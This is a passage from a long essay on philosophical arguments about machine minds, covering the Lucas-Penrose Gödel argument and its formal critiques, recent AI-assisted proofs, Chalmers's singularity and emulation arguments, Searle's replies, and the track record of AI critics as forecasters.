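Koellner put this into a formal framework that separates what a system can prove, what is true, and what an idealized human mind could ever prove. To help Lucas's side, he gave the idealized mind enormous powers, including knowledge of logical truths with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. In this framework one can prove Gödel's either-or conclusion, and also that an idealized mind cannot know of any particular machine that it is that machine. But William Reinhardt showed that the framework allows the mind to be a machine, and Timothy Carlson showed that the mind can even know that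 it is some machine, as long as it does not know which. Koellner thinks people may have mistaken "I cannot know which machine I am" for "I am not a machine".

### From mathematics to quantum physics

Penrose learned of Gödel's theorem in a logic course at Cambridge in 1952 or 1953. Replying to critics, Penrose (1996) recalls that his earlier view was probably close to strong AI, and that he had worried that some mathematical truths might lie beyond human reason. The theorem persuaded him that reason can go beyond any fixed set of rules that people have grounds to trust.

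In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose argued that mathematicians do not judge truth by following an algorithm, a mechanical step-by-step procedure. They make these judgments with their brains, so if he was right, the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate. Penrose went further than Searle, who accepted that a computer could simulate a brain.

Penrose thought such a process could arise only in an important gap in physics, between the quantum theory of very small things and the classical physics of everyday objects. In quantum theory a particle can be in a combination of several states, but a measurement finds only one. Penrose proposed that the unknown physics of this change is noncomputable. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he connected the change with gravity and suggested that it happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside nerve cells. According to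 the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, he thought explaining consciousness might require a revolution in physics.

Chalmers saw little reason to accept Penrose's physical proposal without the argument from Gödel. He added that it is no easier to see why quantum processes in microtubules should produce consciousness than why computation should. Penrose said he had other motives for the proposal but agreed, for the sake of discussion, to let it depend on the argument from Gödel.

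### Inspecting the system

*Shadows of the Mind* contains two arguments. In the first, Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" algorithm to find out what is true. Chalmers accepts this, because people who knew that their algorithm was sound would also know that its Gödel sentence was true, and the algorithm could not prove that sentence. The conclusion leaves open the possibility that mathematicians use a sound algorithm but cannot tell that it is sound.

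The first argument tries to rule this out. If people know that they are sound and that F captures their reasoning, then they know that F is sound. But Chalmers sees no reason to think that people could find out by introspection which formal system they are. They might find out by studying the brain, but that would be outside evidence. F could also use such evidence to learn that G(F) is true, without contradiction, because Gödel's theorem limits only what F can prove by itself.

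Penrose also argued that people shown F could see that it was sound just by examining it. He thought they would see that its axioms were true, and that they could hardly have been relying on rules of inference they found "fundamentally dubious". Chalmers replied that F might be a simulation of a whole brain that takes in a statement and outputs yes or no. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the program. For example, nobody can check a neural network's connections one by one for validity.

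In his 1996 reply, Penrose said that he had never called a sound algorithm whose soundness we could not recognize logically impossible, only very far-fetched. Such an algorithm would have to handle mathematics beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and that mathematics played no part in the survival of early humans. He thought it more likely that natural selection had favored a general, noncomputational capacity to understand. His opponents can reply that selection could also have favored a general, computational capacity to learn and reason.

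### The argument from "I am F"

The second argument in *Shadows of the Mind* does not require anyone to examine F. Chalmers thought it much better than the first and regretted that Penrose had buried it at the back of a long chapter. In the form that Penrose gave it in 1996, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F captures every method of mathematical proof that people could in principle use.
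2. These methods are sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an axiom. Adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound, so F′ is sound.
4. The Gödel sentence G(F′) is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
5. I have now worked out that if I am F, then G(F′) is true. If I am F, then F can work this out too.
6. F′ includes F and the axiom "I am F", so F′ can prove G(F′).
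7. This contradicts step 4, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other system.

Chalmers summarized Penrose's argument as starting from "I know that I am F", which would show only that people could never discover which system they are. Penrose replied that he needed only to suppose "I am F", and that his conclusion was therefore stronger.

### Chalmers's derivation

Chalmers located the fault in step 2, where the reasoner claims to know that human methods of proof are sound. With help from Daryl McCullough, another of Penrose's critics, he adapted a result by the logician Martin Löb to show that this claim leads to a contradiction by itself.

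Let B(A) mean "I believe A", where believing something means holding it beyond any doubt. Chalmers considered a reasoner, human or machine, that can do Peano arithmetic and meets four conditions:

- **Condition 1.** If it asserts A, it also asserts B(A).
- **Condition 2.** It asserts that if it believes A, and believes that A implies C, then it believes C.
- **Condition 3.** It asserts that if it believes A, then it believes that it believes A.
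- **Condition 4.** It asserts not-B(false), meaning that it does not believe a contradiction.

Gödel's method of self-reference also supplies a sentence G that is equivalent to not-B(G), or "I do not believe this sentence". The reasoner can then derive each of these lines:

| Line | Assertion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | G if and only if not-B(G) | How G was built |
| 2 | If B(G), then B(not-B(G)) | The reasoner believes line 1 (condition 1), so if it believes G, it believes what G implies (condition 2) |
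| 3 | If B(G), then B(B(G)) | Condition 3 |
| 4 | If B(G), then B(false) | By lines 2 and 3 it would believe both B(G) and not-B(G), and by conditions 1 and 2 it would believe the contradiction that follows |
| 5 | not-B(false) | Condition 4 |
| 6 | not-B(G) | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | G | Lines 1 and 6 |
| 8 | B(G) | Line 7 and condition 1 |

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other. Chalmers's own version is slightly longer. Its last line cites the wrong earlier lines, but the reasoning is valid once those references are corrected.

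Penrose had blamed his contradiction on the supposition that a formal system captures human reasoning, but a similar contradiction can be derived without assuming that the reasoner is a computer. Chalmers rejected condition 4 because he thought conditions 1 to 3 were hard to give up and that Penrose himself relied on them. He concluded that people may well be sound but cannot know it beyond doubt.

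### Penrose's answer and the later logic

Penrose found it hard to believe that mathematicians could not trust their own proofs, since the purpose of a proof is to produce belief. He proposed limiting what the reasoner may assert. He used the term "P-sentence" for a statement that a particular computation never stops. For example, "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" is a P-sentence because it amounts to saying that a program searching for an exception will run forever. Penrose imagined a being that asserts all the true P-sentences and nothing else. It can consistently believe that all its assertions are true, because it never has to assert Chalmers's sentence G, which is not a P-sentence. He compared this to set theory, where mathematicians avoid contradiction by not reasoning about the set of all sets.

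The example shows that a reasoner can trust itself without contradiction if it limits what it asserts. Penrose's argument may not stay within that limit. In step 5, the reasoner has to establish "if I am F, then G(F′)". Neither this sentence nor "I am F" is a P-sentence, so a guarantee that covers only P-sentences does not extend to that step.

Logicians who tried to make the argument precise encountered related problems. In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, Shapiro found that the argument seems to need unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, which would make its premises inconsistent. The usual restrictions on these notions either invalidate the reasoning or add further presuppositions. In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern found that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formalization. He did construct a theory in which Penrose's general strategy works,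 but he thought the resulting argument implausible.

In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner used a system called DTK, in which paradoxical sentences such as "this sentence is false" are indeterminate, meaning neither true nor false. Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK. DTK can neither prove nor refute that the mind surpasses every machine, and the same is true of the claim that there are problems no human proof can solve.

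The Italian philosophers Corradini and Galvan partly defended Penrose against Koellner, who had objected that two steps in Penrose's argument apply rules for truth and knowledge to indeterminate formulas. In *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (2022), they replied that the steps are legitimate if the formulas concern only arithmetic. They concluded that if a formal system captures all the arithmetic people can know, people also know at least one truth outside arithmetic that the system cannot derive. This would distinguish minds from machines but give people no advantage in mathematics. In *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* (2024), they allowed that a machine might derive mathematical statements beyond human knowledge, in which case people could not know that the machine was consistent.

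Feferman thought a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but said that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that opinion. He also listed technical errors in *Shadows of the Mind*. For instance, Penrose had written that adding the Gödel sentence G(F) to a consistent system F always gives another consistent system. A counterexample is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". This system is consistent, because Peano arithmetic cannot disprove the axiom. But its Gödel sentence is equivalent to the statement that the whole system is consistent. That statement implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so adding it contradicts the axiom.

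Feferman did not think such errors ruined the argument, and Penrose accepted the corrections. They disagreed more seriously about how people know that a system is sound. Penrose thought people understand what the system's axioms are about and see that the axioms are true. Feferman answered that logicians can also justify a system by showing that it is consistent if a simpler, more trusted system is. He added that most everyday mathematics needs only fairly weak systems, so confidence in it does not depend on direct insight into a realm of infinite sets.

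### The AI proofs of 2026

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he found it with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, and that the proof also covers a more general form of the hypothesis. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the developers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Dozens of them had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted it.

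Other results had come earlier in the year. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, mention that in May AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. OpenAI released a proof settling the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September and hundreds more solutions to open questions in October. Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would prove an important new theorem had come true, though decades after his deadline.

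These proofs do not refute Penrose's argument, which concerns everything that people could in principle prove. Rubinstein checked the Riemann proof and found that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it lies within a single formal system. A computer listing all of that system's theorems would eventually have reached it, which is consistent with Gödel's theorem. A direct counterexample to Penrose would be a machine that could prove everything people can ever know, and no number of individual theorems would show that a machine can do that.

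The proofs do count against a broader claim, that major mathematical discoveries need a noncomputable faculty. Listing theorems until the right one turns up would take far too long to be useful. Feferman wrote in 1995 that mathematicians find proofs through heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration, and that machines cannot share the understanding this involves. Penrose similarly thought that mathematicians perceive the idea behind a proof and that the symbols matter much less. Programs on digital computers have now helped to find proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for generations, so computation can supply much of what such discoveries require. One could credit the insight to the people involved, and De Toffoli and Duede report a heated dispute about how much people contributed to the Navier–Stokes proof, but it is harder to explain hundreds of solutions released at once this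 way.

De Toffoli and Duede object that a real proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, which they say the AI proofs have not done. Human understanding does lag behind the proofs. Two days after the Riemann proof appeared, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide to it, written with the help of three AI systems, that still left thirteen necessary steps unproved. But the objection is about what people gain from a proof, whereas Penrose's argument was about which truths a machine can establish. Whether the machine understands the proof is a separate question, closer to the one Searle raised with the Chinese Room.

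The Riemann hypothesis can also be stated as a P-sentence, the kind to which Penrose limited his argument. It now follows that Koellner's example, Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis added, is consistent. People could not see this by examining the system, and learned it from a proof that an AI helped to find and computers checked.

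## Chalmers's answer to the critics, 2010 and after

In 1965, the year Dreyfus compared AI to alchemy, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so he argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. He expected one to be built by 2000.

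Academics paid little attention to the idea for decades. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated it as a series of premises, so that opponents would have to say which one they rejected. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

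1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. Soon after AI exists, absent defeaters, AI+ will exist.
3. Soon after AI+ exists, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over half.

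Chalmers supported the step to AI+ by noting that people can improve almost any program or learning method once it works. The step to AI++ depends on his proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If instead a 10 percent gain in one generation led to only 5 percent in the next, then 2.5 percent and so on, the total gain would level off at about 21 percent. The objections of Dreyfus, Searle and Penrose apply mainly to the first step, the arrival of human-level AI.

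### The emulation argument

Chalmers's main argument for that step relies on brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to approximately reproduce its patterns of behavior.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate it.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

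Chalmers treated the brain as a machine, meaning a complex system of parts that interact according to laws, as the parts of every other organ seem to do. He thought people would be able to emulate it because a simulation can follow physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and because biology and computing keep advancing. The emulation would behave roughly as a person does, and he took that to be enough for AI.

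Lucas denied that the brain is a machine, or at least that any machine could match the mind. Chalmers read Dreyfus and Penrose as denying that a computer could ever emulate human thought. Searle and Ned Block argued that even a successful emulation need not have a mind or intelligence.

This classification fits Penrose, who thought the brain uses noncomputable physics, which a simulation could not reproduce. It fits Dreyfus less well, because in 1965 he had called simulating a brain's physics hopeless only in practice. Chalmers allowed centuries for such a simulation, so Dreyfus's doubts count against the premise only if the practical difficulties last that long.

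### What counts as a defeater

Chalmers qualified his conclusion with the words "absent defeaters", which can look like an exception made to protect it from his critics. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard an early version as a talk, wrote on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) that the phrase meant absent anything that may get in the way. On that reading, the argument would show almost nothing, because anyone can agree that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

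Chalmers used the word "defeater" more narrowly in the paper, to mean anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Nuclear war, an energy shortage, a general reluctance to build AI, and a government ban could each do this. He thought the most likely defeaters were a lack of will and deliberate prevention. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might block such research, most thought it would not, because a foreign power might then build AI first.

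All these cases assume that people have the capacity. Penrose claims that nobody could make a computer think as people do, even in peacetime, with unlimited money and the will to succeed. If he is right, the premise about emulating the brain is false, and adding "absent defeaters" does not make it true. Chalmers admitted that the distinction can be unclear, since a lack of resources may mean either that people cannot use a capacity or that they never had it. But he treated the critics' views as objections to his premises, so he had to answer them.

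### If the brain is not a computer

Chalmers replied to Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus that an AI need not be a classical computer, or any kind of computer. Penrose regards the brain as a mechanical system, though one with noncomputable processes, and Dreyfus allowed that it might work mechanically without symbolic rules, as a neural network does. If either is right, engineers could build artificial systems that use the same processes. The reply also counters Lucas's argument from Gödel, which applies only to machines whose output matches some formal system.

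This successfully answers the claim that artificial intelligence is impossible. It also requires Chalmers to concede very little to Dreyfus, because neural networks run on ordinary digital computers. In 2010 Chalmers doubted that anyone would reach AI by writing the whole program by hand, but he thought machine learning might succeed, and it has since produced language models.

The reply requires much more in Penrose's case. Engineers would need physics that nobody has worked out and devices that nobody knows how to design. Progress in ordinary computing gives little reason to expect this within centuries. The step to AI+ is also less certain. As Chalmers pointed out, emulating brains more accurately does not make them more intelligent, so people would have to speed the emulations up, run them in large groups or modify them. All of this is fairly easy in software, but it might not be in a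 device built on Penrose's unknown physics.

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on the paper, and Chalmers answered them in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that human minds belong to a class of systems more powerful than any ordinary computer, so AI can never reach the human level. He also argued that an ordinary computer can never create a system in that class. Chalmers found little reason to think that minds belong to it. If they do, he wrote, some natural process must give them that power, and engineers could use that process too. An ordinary computer might direct the building of such a machine if it could observe and manipulate the right things in the physical world.

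Susan Greenfield, Francis Heylighen and Chris Nunn worried, much as Dreyfus had, that AI would leave out understanding, embodiment and culture. Chalmers answered that designers could give an AI a robot body and other intelligent systems to interact with, or could simulate a brain's surroundings along with the brain. Replying to another critic's worry about complexity, he guessed that people would simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed another century for the rest of the brain's structure and one more for the body and environment. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates", and a deadline centuries away makes his case much easier to defend.

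Chalmers's second argument for human-level AI was that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. However rare that luck is, only beings who result from it can consider the question. Chalmers conceded enough to this and other objections that he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on the emulation argument.

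Chalmers left one objection to the emulation argument open. If some part of the mind is nonphysical and affects what the brain does, a simulation of the brain's physics would leave out one of the causes of behavior. People might find a way to emulate or create the nonphysical part, but if not, human-level AI might be impossible. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness. He saw little evidence for a nonphysical influence that nobody could emulate, but he thought too little was known about the brain and consciousness to rule one out.

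### Intelligence as behavior

Chalmers answered Searle and Block by stipulating that, for the purposes of his argument, intelligence is a matter of behavior and dispositions to behave, where behavior means whatever physical output a system produces. Systems that act superintelligently would transform the world whether or not they are conscious or understand anything. Searle could hardly object, since the Chinese Room argument assumes from the start that the program performs perfectly. But Chalmers had to give up any conclusion about minds, because a superintelligence under his definition might have no thoughts at all.

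Searle addressed superintelligence in "What Your Computer Can't Know" (The New York Review of Books, October 9, 2014), a review of Luciano Floridi's *The 4th Revolution* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In the latter, Bostrom warns that machines far more intelligent than people could be catastrophic for humanity. Searle started from a distinction, explained in The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), between things like mountains, which exist whatever anyone thinks, and things like money, which exist only because of people's attitudes. He put computation by machines in the second category. In a passage quoted in New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017), he wrote that a person who adds 2 and 2 really computes, while a pocket calculator only goes through electrical changes that people interpret as adding.

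Searle similarly argued that Deep Blue had not literally played chess against Kasparov, because it was not conscious of playing. He held that a computer without consciousness also has no motives, and concluded that superintelligent computers rising up to kill people were "not a real danger". He acknowledged that a conscious programmer could build robots to kill every human in sight.

That concession undermines most of the reassurance. Searle was right that a machine without motives cannot be malicious, but it can still endanger people, and Bostrom's warning did not depend on malice. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replied that the danger of AI lies in its behavior. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, argued similarly in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), pointing out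 that Bostrom had taken no position on whether a superintelligence would be conscious and had called "true intentionality" irrelevant to his concerns. MIRI gave the example of the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 when faulty code made millions of automated trading decisions.

Searle's essay also compared an artificial brain to an artificial heart. An artificial heart pumps blood, but a computer model of a heart does not. He thought an artificial brain would likewise need the brain's power to cause consciousness, which emulation would not supply. Ned O'Gorman objected in The Hedgehog Review that an artificial heart copies only some of what a heart does, and may not skip a beat in terror. Searle's comparison therefore does not settle which of the brain's powers an artificial brain would need.

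### Uploading and consciousness

Chalmers's definition of intelligence does not help someone decide whether to upload their mind from their brain to a computer. If the upload behaved exactly like the person but had no experiences, then arguably that person would no longer exist. Chalmers therefore had to take up the question he had set aside, whether a machine can be conscious. He argued against the view, which he attributed to Searle and Block, that only biological systems can be conscious.

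Like Pylyshyn in 1980, Chalmers imagined devices replacing a brain's neurons one by one without changing the person's behavior. Consciousness must then disappear suddenly, fade gradually or remain. If it disappeared when one component was replaced, engineers could replace that component in ten smaller pieces, then divide the pieces again. Eventually, replacing a single neuron, or part of one, would make the difference between full consciousness and none, which he thought extremely unlikely. If consciousness faded, someone halfway through might see only in black and white while describing colors and insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers found it hard to believe that a conscious being could be so wrong about its own experience, and he concluded that consciousness would remain.

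On this view, consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. Chalmers compared consciousness to being a computer, which is true of a simulated computer, and contrasted it with wetness, which a simulated rainstorm lacks. In his heart example, Searle treats consciousness as more like wetness.

The argument is harder for Searle to answer than an appeal to behavior, because he has to say how consciousness would be lost. But Chalmers assumed that computation can reproduce what each neuron does, which Penrose would dispute. Chalmers also found it plausible that people who say nothing has changed believe what they say. Searle could answer that their beliefs fade along with their experiences, until there is no one left who could be mistaken. In 2012 Chalmers agreed that fading consciousness is strange but logically possible, and that his reasons for expecting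 machines to be conscious are not conclusive.

### The critics as forecasters

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, asked what the critics' arguments implied about the future of AI and how accurate those predictions had been. They were most impressed by Dreyfus, who turned out to be a much better forecaster than the organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference. In 1965 Dreyfus was an outsider with no background in AI, and Armstrong and his colleagues thought people at the time had good reasons to doubt him. The Dartmouth organizers included leading experts on computers and information theory, but they had expected ten people to make a significant advance in a single summer on problems such as getting machines to use language.

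Armstrong and colleagues credited Dreyfus with seeing that ambiguity and context would cause trouble, and why. They also thought he overstated the limits of digital computers. By 2014, a computer had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues use ambiguous language.

Lucas's argument was harder to test because it sets no clear limit on what a machine can do. Armstrong and colleagues drew from it only the weaker prediction that self-reference would cause problems for advanced AI. They also found that the argument rests on an unstated assumption that a real computer program resembles an ideal reasoner that instantly knows everything it can prove. A program might be more like a person, who holds inconsistent beliefs and copes with them.

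From the intuitions behind Searle's Chinese Room they took three predictions:

- Philosophical progress on how syntax differs from semantics may help people design better AI.
- Supporters of symbolic AI wrongly credit simple programs with understanding, and their approach will fail.
- A project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies only the mind's functions.

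Armstrong and colleagues judged the first two predictions correct, citing the move away from symbolic AI, and thought it too early to judge the third. The decline of symbolic AI supports the prediction that it would fail, but doesn't show that philosophical progress helped anyone replace it. The prediction about brain-like components now looks doubtful, because language models converse fluently on ordinary digital hardware. But it was never a good test of Searle's view, because Armstrong and colleagues derived it by assuming that a system without understanding would find understanding harder to simulate, and Searle had allowed that a program might simulate it perfectly.
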